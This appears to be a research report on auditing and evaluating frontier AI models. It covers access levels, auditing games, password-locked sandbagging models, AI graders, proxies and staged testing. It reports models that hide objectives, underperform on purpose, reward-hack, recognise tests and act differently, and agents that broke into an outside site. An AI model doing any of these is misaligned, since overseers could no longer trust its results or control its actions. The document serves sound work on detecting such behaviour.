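*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into levels. It classes help from the developer's staff as outside-the-box access, but the table lists that help separately because a developer can share documents without allowing interviews.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sending inputs and reading outputs | Test questions, hand-written attacks, attacks copied from other models |
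| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Attacks guided by that information |
| White-box | The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and internal activity, with permission to train it further | Stronger automated attacks, study of the model's internals, fine-tuning |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, internal test results | Checks on data and methods, better-aimed tests |
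| Staff | Conversations with the people who built and tested the model | Explanations, practical help and new leads |

When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, the known outside audits of leading models had relied mainly on black-box access. They argued that such an audit can show that a failure exists, but that no finite number of queries can rule out failures. The auditor has to guess which inputs matter. Queries also test the product as a whole, so the auditor cannot tell whether the model is safe or a filter is blocking its worst answers.

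White-box access gives auditors evidence that queries can't. Suppose an auditor wants to show that a model does not pander to users' politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect examples in which it did not. The evidence is stronger if a program that reads the model's internal activity cannot tell whether the user claimed to be liberal or conservative, because the model then has no internal difference on which to base different answers. Auditors can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed.

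Google claimed in 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated, though they accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive and that methods for reading a model's internals are imperfect. Three of these researchers worked at Apollo Research, an auditor that would benefit from wider access.

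To reduce the risk of leaks, they suggest letting auditors either run white-box tests through an interface that prevents copying or work on the developer's premises.

The paper explains which techniques each level of access allows but does not measure how much more auditors find with greater access. Researchers have since tried to measure this by planting known flaws in models and asking auditors to find them.

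### The hidden-objective game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring system used in its training and to hide this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query it.

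The result is weak evidence for wider access because only one team worked without the extra access, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky. That team also lacked both the weights and the training data, so the comparison cannot show which of the two mattered.

### AuditBench

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor instead, which let them run thousands of audits with different tools.

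They trained versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to admit it, which produced 56 models. The agent questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if a grader judged any guess correct.

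The agent could always chat with the model. In 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had one extra tool:

| Tools available | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and user sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and any one of those three tools, without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
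| Chat and honesty steering (white-box) | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues plain text instead of answering in a chat. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply. All three are black-box tools, but an ordinary chat window doesn't offer them. A developer can therefore make an audit more effective by letting auditors control the input format, without revealing the model's internals.

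Across the four groups of models, the five white-box tools had no overall advantage over chat alone. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group that was easiest to audit, made little difference on a second group, and lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on the other two.

How a behaviour was trained into a model mattered more than most of the tools did. Half of the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and the other half from conversations demonstrating it. Text completion with a helper succeeded about 85% of the time on the first half and, by implication, only about 31% on the second. An auditor who tested this tool only on models trained with documents would greatly overestimate it. On the hardest group, whose training had also penalised confessions, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

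White-box tools did help with some behaviours. With chat alone, auditors found one model's hidden bias against AI regulation in one of 16 audits. A tool that breaks the model's internal activity into recognisable concepts raised this to eight, and another that describes the activity in words raised it to 14. But two of the black-box tools with a helper reached 15. For a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, none of the white-box tools helped, while user sampling with a helper succeeded in 15 of 16 audits.

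Extra access can make an audit worse. Honesty steering alters a model's internal activity to make it more truthful, but the altered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on false leads. In other cases the agent did not use useful tools, such as text completion, which it never used in two-thirds of the audits where it had the tool without a helper.

These results may understate the value of white-box access to a skilled team, because the auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model with a short budget. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may get more out of the same tools. They also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than flaws that arise on their own. Their main results come from a single base model. The agent could not see the training data or company documents, or fine-tune the model, in any of the 13 set-ups.

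### Models that underperform on purpose

A test of dangerous abilities fails if the model sandbags, meaning it hides what it can do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well auditors can detect this. A red team at UK AISI prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, did worse on some tests unless the input contained a password, and their better scores with the password showed that they still had the ability. The other three were benign, though two had quirks, such as switching languages while reasoning.

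A team of three or four auditors, who knew none of this, first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple programs that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. They then had another 80 person-hours, when they could train the models. To win, they had to assign every sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every benign one no more than 50%.

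| Model | Truth | Probability given without training access | Probability given with training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Both results were worse than guessing. After the first phase, they were confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release, which was false assurance.

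Reading transcripts and trying prompts misled the auditors most. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model, and some prompts improved the benign models as much as the sandbagging ones. The probes showed signs of deception in Cedar, but they also raised false alarms on other models, and the auditors did not trust them enough to act on them. In an earlier trial with simpler models, auditors using black-box methods caught one of two sandbagging models and did not wrongly flag any benign ones. Black-box access may therefore be enough to catch crude sandbagging.

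With training access, the auditors fine-tuned a model on a single correct answer to a task and measured how much its score rose on the whole test. Cedar's scores rose sharply. On every task where the method was tried, during the game or afterwards, it restored all the ability that Cedar and Oak had been hiding.

The auditors could not save effort by training a model on one kind of task to check for sandbagging on another. Training Cedar on a science question raised its hacking score by 17 points, but Oak sandbagged only on hacking, and training it on other tasks did not reveal this. Training the models to stop refusing requests did not help with either model.

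The drawback of fine-tuning is that it can teach a model new skills as well as reveal those it already had. Baobab gained 10 points on science questions after fine-tuning, so the auditors continued to suspect it. A trusted model used for comparison also gained 10 points, on a reasoning test. Later analysis showed that fine-tuning on one example would have raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points, although the password raised it by only 13.

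How much these false positives matter depends on the question. An auditor checking whether a model is hiding something may wrongly conclude that a benign model is. But if a developer only needs to know how capable the model could become in a user's hands, a score that rises after light training is useful regardless of why it rises.

The auditors also had more time in the second phase, so training access may not explain everything they learned. Taylor and colleagues caution that models with a password may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for reasons of their own. They had ten models and one team of auditors across both games, so they could not estimate a detection rate. Open-ended research tasks may also have no correct answer to fine-tune on.

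Access to a model's written reasoning is easier to provide. OpenAI reports that several outside organisations given this access found cases of sandbagging or scheming that might not have been visible otherwise. Reading the reasoning would not have exposed Cedar, because it was trained directly to underperform and could do so without reasoning about it.

### When time runs out first

In the second phase, the auditors did not have time to run all the tests they were allowed to run. They did not train any model on the hacking tasks, where Oak was sandbagging, and did not train Yew at all. Taylor and colleagues later concluded that this training would probably have exposed Oak and cleared Yew, raising the number of models classified correctly from two to four. That estimate is optimistic because they already knew the answers, but it suggests that the shortage of time hurt the auditors' results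 as much as any limit on access.

Developers have also cut testing time. OpenAI reportedly went from months of testing for GPT-4 to days for later models. According to TechBriefly (2025), drawing on an April 2025 Financial Times report, testers found some of GPT-4's concerning abilities only after two months. They would have missed those abilities in a week of the same testing.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI cited time saved by automated tests. Automation plausibly saves time on tests that a program can run and grade, but it may save less when testers do not yet know what they are looking for.

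The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had fine-tuned only older, less capable models to check for misuse. OpenAI said that no standard required such tests and that it followed best practice. If the report was right, OpenAI had not tested its newer models with fine-tuning, the method that later worked best in the sandbagging game. The reports, which rely largely on unnamed testers, do not identify any danger that a shortened test missed.

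### What internal data added

Some questions can't be answered by testing released models. In 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which depended partly on unreleased models. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR had access to internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI was much of the reason.

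Including the unreleased models changed the estimate only slightly. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a document Anthropic published with an earlier model put the rate of progress at about 1.7 times its former level, and that including the newer internal models raised this to about 1.9. Both numbers fall within the uncertainty range for METR's figure, which is 1.5 to 2.8 according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

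Internal access was more useful for explaining the trend. thezvi argues that the public models alone were consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that the unreleased models ruled this out. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

The interviews and staff polls are harder to interpret. On average, employees using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but measured progress had only doubled. The employees may have overestimated the benefit, or something else may have limited progress.

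Access to internal evidence also lets an auditor check a company's own account. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey about the use of its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report using non-public material and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, questions and framing. The report also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. In November, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

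Anthropic redacted much of the November evidence, so the public saw far less of it than METR did and has to trust METR's judgement on the rest. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group Says* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

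### Embedded assessors

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems in September 2026. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to place "embedded assessors" inside the company.

The assessors get far more than black-box access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the task, they can use unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and internal documents, and can talk to the researchers responsible. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

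The limits are mainly on scope and access to staff. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can examine only agreed claims, models and periods, and can speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though it may suggest others. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Von Arx values interviews because employees can tell auditors what they are missing.

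In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi describes the terms on which Apollo can publish its findings. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

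METR had proposed a broader survey of misaligned behaviour, but its first task covers a single large training run. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. As thezvi points out, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to more employees. The terms allow more than most earlier audits did, but less than Altman promised. The assessors have published no findings, so nobody can say what the limits will cause them to miss.

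### Matching access to the question

Chat access is often enough to find behaviour that a model shows openly. In AuditBench, an agent using only chat identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but it found a tendency to defer to mistaken users in only 17. Giving it transcripts of longer conversations from an automated auditing tool raised the second result to 41 but cut the first to 37. A developer limited to black-box audits should therefore use more than one method.

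When a model conceals a behaviour, letting auditors control the input format is the useful addition that takes the fewest resources. White-box tools are worth providing when the auditors have practised with them on several kinds of model and know how often the tools raise false alarms. Removing these tools loses less protection if the auditors would not have known how to use them.

To establish the most a model can do, auditors need permission to fine-tune it and enough time to do so on every kind of task that matters to the decision. If they lack either, a low score should not justify weaker safeguards when the model may be sandbagging.

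Auditors need internal data and documents to check claims about training, unreleased models or a company's conduct. The evidence that interviews help is weaker, because no experiment covered here compared audits with and without them. A developer that restricts interviews to save time or protect secrets therefore cannot know how much protective value it is losing.

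## Replacing human trials and expert graders with proxies

Some tests need people as well as models. To find out whether AI helps amateurs do dangerous laboratory work, a tester has to put amateurs in a laboratory, and judging whether a technical answer is harmful may take a specialist. People are slow and expensive, so testers often use a proxy, a cheaper measurement that stands in for the outcome they care about. Each of these common substitutions depends on an assumption:

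| Full version | Proxy | What the proxy assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of whether people do a dangerous task better with AI | Questions that test the model's knowledge | People can draw out that knowledge and act on it |
| Experts who grade the model's answers | Another AI model as grader | The grader's mistakes are rare, or the tester can correct them |
| Realistic scenarios | Simple artificial ones | The model behaves the same way in both |

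### Knowledge questions instead of human trials

In 2025, leading models outscored experts on questions about laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and biological knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models help novices in a real laboratory. The study recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly given access to the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers.

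The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a research virus instead of a dangerous one. The main measure was the share who completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The table compares the result with two predictions made before the result was known.

| Completion of the core tasks | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
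|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% | 2.1 |
| Forecast by specialists and expert forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% | 2.3 |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.8 |

The AI group did better on some lesser measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though chance could explain the difference. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62).

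Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not always get useful answers or recognise bad ones. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Question sets do not test for these obstacles because experts write the questions in technical language and nobody has to carry out the answers.

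The trial is weaker evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend deciding beforehand how large an increase would be worrying, then testing whether the results rule it out. They measure the increase, called uplift, as the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, and give fivefold as an example of a worrying increase. Hong and colleagues' upper limit of 2.62 rules out a fivefold increase on a typical task, but not a doubling.

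That limit applies to mid-2025 models and to novices with four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case. In their trial, novices could do less than the models' high scores suggested, but a later model with similar scores might be easier to use.

### Opinions instead of a control group

In a cheaper kind of human study, every participant uses the model and then reports how much it helped. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's November 2026 system card on such an exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2. Of the 16 participants who worked on a scenario involving viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with an earlier model.

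These figures depend on people's guesses about work they did not do. Such guesses were unreliable in Hong and colleagues' trial. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did. The forecasters were also wrong about the success rates and the effect of AI. Estimates of time saved can show that a newer model seems more useful than an older one, but measuring uplift requires a group that works without AI.

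### AI graders instead of experts

An AI grader can score thousands of answers in the time an expert needs for a few. But many published accuracy figures come from comparing the grader with another AI instead of an expert, or from testing it on a different kind of judgement.

In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 assess the safety of each conversation just after replying. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. It flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The comparison cannot detect harms that both systems miss. But self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not, so the stronger classifier is not always right when the two disagree.

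Even a 1% false-positive rate matters when harm is rare. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a grader with these error rates will produce about 13 false alarms for every real case it finds.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared AI with experts on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. In 60% of pairs, Fable 5 picked the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Guessing would score 50%, and human researchers would score an estimated 77%. With only 92 pairs, the model's standard error is about 5 points, so its result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Choosing between research proposals is also a different skill from recognising a harmful answer. Biroli's check of jailbreak grading is closer to that task, and it showed that people agree with some AI graders far more often than with others.

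Some AI grading errors follow a pattern. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports Anthropic's warning that AI graders may overlook harmful information, prefer longer answers or favour models from their own developer. A grader might also pass an answer with harmful details because it includes a warning.

### Why more grades do not remove a grader's bias

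Anthropic's general guide for developers recommends many automated grades over fewer high-quality human ones. That works when the grader's errors are random, because they then tend to cancel out. If a grader's scores are wrong by *b* points on average and vary by *s* points from one answer to the next, the typical error after *n* answers is:

√(*b*² + *s*²/*n*)

With a bias of 5 points and a spread of 30, the typical error is 5.8 points after grading 100 answers and 5.0 after grading 10,000. The extra 9,900 grades remove almost all the random error but none of the bias. They also make the result look more precise, because the usual margin of error covers only random error.

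*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, UK AISI and elsewhere, shows this in practice. A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, so their scores no longer distinguish them. The researchers gave an AI judge two models' correct solutions to the same easy task and asked which model was more capable. They used many such verdicts to predict how new models would do on harder tasks. The average squared error was about a fifth of the error from assuming that every new model would match the average of the older ones.

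Giving the judge more solutions improved some predictions but had little effect on others. In at least two cases, the predictions got worse as the number of solutions grew and did not recover, which the researchers attribute to the judge's errors reinforcing one another. In one of these cases, this likely happened because the method stays close to the older models' average when it has few verdicts and gives the judge's verdicts more weight as they accumulate. A panel of judges did little better than one well-chosen judge, as one would expect if the judges share the same biases.

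In one example of such a bias, two models gave the right answer to a physics question, one briefly and the other with a full derivation. The judge preferred the derivation regardless of which answer came first, and missed a mistake in it. Adding more questions would not correct a bias towards answers that look rigorous.

The judge's errors also changed with the type of model. Early in 2025, developers released the first wave of reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. The researchers had matched the judge's verdicts to the abilities of older models, and their predictions greatly underestimated the reasoning models in mathematics. The average squared error was 6.20 for reasoning models and 0.24 for other models released at the time. Hiding the reasoning from the judge reduced the error only to 3.37.

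### Correcting AI grades with a small expert sample

In its guidance on "graders you can validate," Anthropic advises outside researchers to compare graders with expert labels, report how often the two agree, and read some transcripts by hand. The agreement rate alone can be misleading. If 5% of answers are harmful, a grader that calls every answer safe will agree with experts 95% of the time.

A small expert sample can do more than check the grader, because it also provides an estimate of the bias. The tester subtracts that bias from the automated result, much as the correction for short benchmarks adjusts for an unusually hard sample of questions:

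corrected rate = AI rate on all answers + (expert rate − AI rate on the sample)

Suppose an AI grader marks 600 of 10,000 answers (6%) as unsafe. Experts then grade 500 of the answers, chosen at random, without seeing the AI's grades:

| | Experts: unsafe | Experts: safe |
|---|---|---|
| AI grader: unsafe | 22 | 3 |
| AI grader: safe | 18 | 457 |

The AI and the experts agree on 96% of the 500 sampled answers, but the AI missed 18 of the 40 that the experts graded unsafe. The experts graded 8% of the sample unsafe and the AI graded 5% unsafe, so correcting the AI's 6% rate for all 10,000 answers means adding 3 percentage points, which gives 9%. A developer that allows up to 7% would release the model based on the AI's grades but hold it back after the correction.

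The precision of the corrected rate depends mainly on how often the two disagree. If they disagree on a share *D* of the sample, and their rates differ by *g*, the standard error is about:

√((*D* − *g*²) / *n*)

Here *D* is 21/500, *g* is 0.03 and *n* is 500, which gives a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 7% and 11%. With the experts' grades alone, the standard error would be 1.2 points, and the experts would need to grade about 900 answers to match the combined method. A more accurate AI grader would save them more work, while a poor one would save little or none.

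The correction works badly for rare harms. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 500 will probably contain none. A better plan is for experts to grade everything the AI flags and a random sample of what it passes. But even if they find nothing harmful in a random sample of 500 from 9,400 passed answers, up to 0.6% of the 9,400, or about 56, could still be harmful by the rule of three.

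A grader may favour some developers' models, so testers should estimate its bias separately for each model. They should also estimate it again whenever the grader changes. The correction treats the experts' judgements as right, so it cannot remove mistakes the experts share.

### Simple scenarios and evaluation awareness

Behaviour evaluations often place a model in an invented situation, such as a fictional company whose secrets it could leak. A short artificial scenario takes little work to write and repeat, but the model may recognise it as a test. This evaluation awareness undermines the result if the model then behaves differently from how it would in real use.

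The simplest measurement counts how often a model mentions, in its answer or written reasoning, that it may be in a test. This count is a minimum, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it. Researchers have also tried steering a model's internal activity to make it less likely to treat the situation as a test. In *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, Anthropic reports that steering reduced the model's stated awareness of being tested but had little effect on its unstated awareness. A model that mentions testing less often may therefore be just as aware of it.

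Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of cases when it believes the situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 80% of runs, the tester will see misbehaviour in only 0.4% of runs. If the model voices its suspicion in 30% of all runs, discarding those runs raises the measured rate to about 0.6%, still less than a third of the true 2%.

Evaluation awareness can also make a new model look safer than its predecessor when it is only better at spotting tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored much better on safety than earlier Claude models but was also highly aware of being tested. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment* argues that this awareness could explain much of the improvement, though probably not most of it, because the model had little context to go on in parts of the evaluation.

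METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 was about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. METR thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic raised its own doubts in its 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic found that its models sometimes recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour, and said they may do so more consistently than researchers believe. It also acknowledged that its methods for measuring this awareness are imperfect.

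A common precaution is to study only transcripts in which the model does not mention being tested. Anthropic's alignment researchers chose the main examples from a set of audits this way, but warned that this was far from sufficient.

### What realism costs

Realistic scenarios take more work to build. Anthropic now bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts and adds realistic infrastructure, such as working computer systems. Complexity also makes the results less precise. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from a model to a whole system, and then to several interacting agents, adds sources of variation. A realistic test may therefore need more trials than a simple one to be equally precise.

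Realistic hacking tests can also be dangerous. Internet access brings a test closer to real use, but it lets the agent attack real targets, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic now requires cyber evaluations to run by default in an isolated environment whose only outside connection is to the model, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. For tests that need the internet, the company works with outside evaluators to determine whether those evaluators can detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task. Isolation reduces the risk of harm, but the model may infer from missing websites and dead connections that it is being tested.

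To avoid making every scenario realistic, testers could run a sample of scenarios in both simple and realistic versions and compare how often the model misbehaves in each. Similar rates would support using simple versions for the rest, at least for that model and that kind of behaviour.

### When the proxy becomes the target

A proxy can stop working once developers train models to do well on it. In May 2026, Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that training a model on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not on separate audits. After that training, the score was no longer a sign of good behaviour more generally. The same can happen by accident if test questions end up in a model's training data.

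Choosing the wrong measure causes a similar problem even when no model is trained on it. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm. A refusal rate is a poor proxy for this because a model that refuses every question about suicide would score perfectly while failing people who need support. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring both harmful answers and needless refusals, and having specialists such as psychologists or biologists help decide what a good answer looks like.

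Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* lists the three steps Anthropic puts first: defining what to measure before testing, checking AI graders against human judgement and reporting uncertainty. It also warns that small design choices can change results, such as whether questions are multiple-choice and how the options are arranged. Anthropic, a developer describing its own practice, advises keeping experts involved even where machines do most of the grading.

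### When a proxy is good enough

The case for proxies is strong. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models before the trial ended, and its results came out six months later. A question set can test each new model within days, in the same way every time. Proxies are also safer, and for the most dangerous tasks they are the only ethical option. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a real biological weapon, and even Hong and colleagues' participants worked on a stand-in.

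A proxy is valid if it predicts the outcome of interest in the models testers now need to assess. A close match in older models is not enough, as the reasoning models showed. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past human trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then predicting each new model's uplift from its scores. They would run new human trials as spot checks and as a second stage when the predicted uplift is worrying.

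This proposal needs more data than anyone has published. Vaccaro and colleagues say existing uplift studies are often too small, lack control groups or use incompatible methods. Their suggested standard for proxy tasks is also lenient. A proxy task should explain more than a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks, which could leave almost three-quarters unexplained. That may be enough to decide which models to study first, but not to rule out a severe harm.

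How accurate a proxy needs to be depends on whether it overstates or understates risk. Knowledge questions overstated what novices could do in 2025, so a developer relying on them would have added safeguards it might not have needed. A grader that misses harmful answers, or a scenario that the model recognises as a test, understates risk and gives false assurance. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* makes the related complaint that models' results on companies' tests for biological and other dangerous capabilities often look strong, and the companies usually do not explain why these results indicate safety.

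Testers who can afford only a few human trials or expert reviews should use them on the strongest models available. In the study of saturated benchmarks, leaving the strongest older models out of the comparison worsened predictions much more than leaving out the weakest.

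## Running the full evaluation only when a cheap test raises concern

Vaccaro and colleagues propose running human trials only when a model's predicted uplift is worrying, which is a form of staged testing. Every model takes a cheap test, called a screen, and only those it flags take the full test. Some hospitals similarly use software to sort mammograms so that radiologists can concentrate on the suspicious ones. A screen has the weaknesses of any proxy, and staging adds another weakness because a dangerous model that passes the screen may not be examined again.

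### What staging saves and loses

Suppose that 10% of models are dangerous. The screen costs 5 units per model and flags 95% of the dangerous models and 20% of the safe ones. The full test costs 100 units and detects 90% of dangerous models. For 1,000 models, staging works like this:

1. The screen flags 95 of the 100 dangerous models and 180 of the 900 safe ones.
2. Testers run the full test on those 275 models.
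3. The full test detects 90% of the 95 dangerous models it covers, or 85.5 on average.

The average cost per model falls from 100 units to 32.5, and sensitivity falls from 90% to 85.5%. The general formula is:

average cost = *c* + *C* × (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *c* is the cost of the screen, *C* the cost of the full test and *p* the share of models that are dangerous. The screen flags a share *s* of dangerous models and a share *f* of safe ones.

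Losing 4.5 points of sensitivity raises the number of dangerous models that get through from 10 to 14.5, an increase of 45%. The tester can make up for this by using the savings for a better full test. The original budget of 100 units per model would allow about 345 units for each flagged model's full test. If that test detected 98% of dangerous models, staged testing would detect 93.1% overall, more than giving every model the ordinary full test.

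Most of the remaining cost comes from false alarms, since 180 of the 275 full tests go to safe models. Flagging half as many safe models would cut the average cost to 23.5 units with no loss of sensitivity, while making the screen free would save only 5 units.

### When both tests miss the same models

The 85.5% figure assumes that the tests' misses are independent. In practice, the same trait may defeat both. A model that recognises tests, for example, may behave well in a short automated one and in a long expert one. The table shows how sensitivity depends on the overlap, and compares staging with running both tests on every model and acting if either raises concern:

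| Overlap between misses | Staged testing | Both tests on every model |
|---|---|---|
| The full test misses every model that the screen misses | 90% | 95% |
| Misses are independent | 85.5% | 99.5% |
| No model escapes both tests | 85% | 100% |

Staging looks harmless when the cheap screen misses only dangerous models that the full test would also miss, because screening first then finds as many dangerous models as running the full test on every model. A developer who compared the two designs might wrongly conclude that the screen catches every dangerous model.

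In staged testing, both tests have to flag a dangerous model before anyone acts, so the two tests don't provide two layers of protection. Running both tests on every model and acting when either one flags a model would add a second layer, but it uses 105 units per model and means acting on every false alarm from the screen.

### When someone aims at the screen

A developer under pressure to release may train a model on questions like those in the screening test, or keep submitting new versions until one passes. If each version of a dangerous model has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten will pass.

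A model may also pass a test without showing the behaviour the test is meant to measure. Business Standard reports that Anthropic has warned about this problem, called reward hacking, in which the model finds a shortcut to a passing score. This can happen when questions are predictable or when the testing environment exposes the answers.

The next table shows what happens to the example as dangerous models get better at passing, while the screen still flags 20% of safe ones:

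| Dangerous models flagged | Average cost | Sensitivity of staged testing | Share of passing models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 32.5 | 85.5% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 28 | 45% | 6.5% |
| 20% | 25 | 18% | 10% |

In the last row, the screen does no better than picking models at random. The cost falls as the screen gets worse, because fewer models go on to the full test. A manager who watches only the budget and the number of alarms would mistake this for an improvement.

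Evaluation awareness does not always make a model look safer. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test still tended to behave better in real use, so the scores remained useful for comparing models. But a correct ranking is not enough for a screen, because the full test is run only when a score crosses a fixed level.

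### How OpenAI combines automated and expert tests

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* combines automated "scalable evaluations" with expert-led "deep dives". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company uses automated tests because it now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and these tests can keep up. The deep dives check that the automated tests measure the right things.

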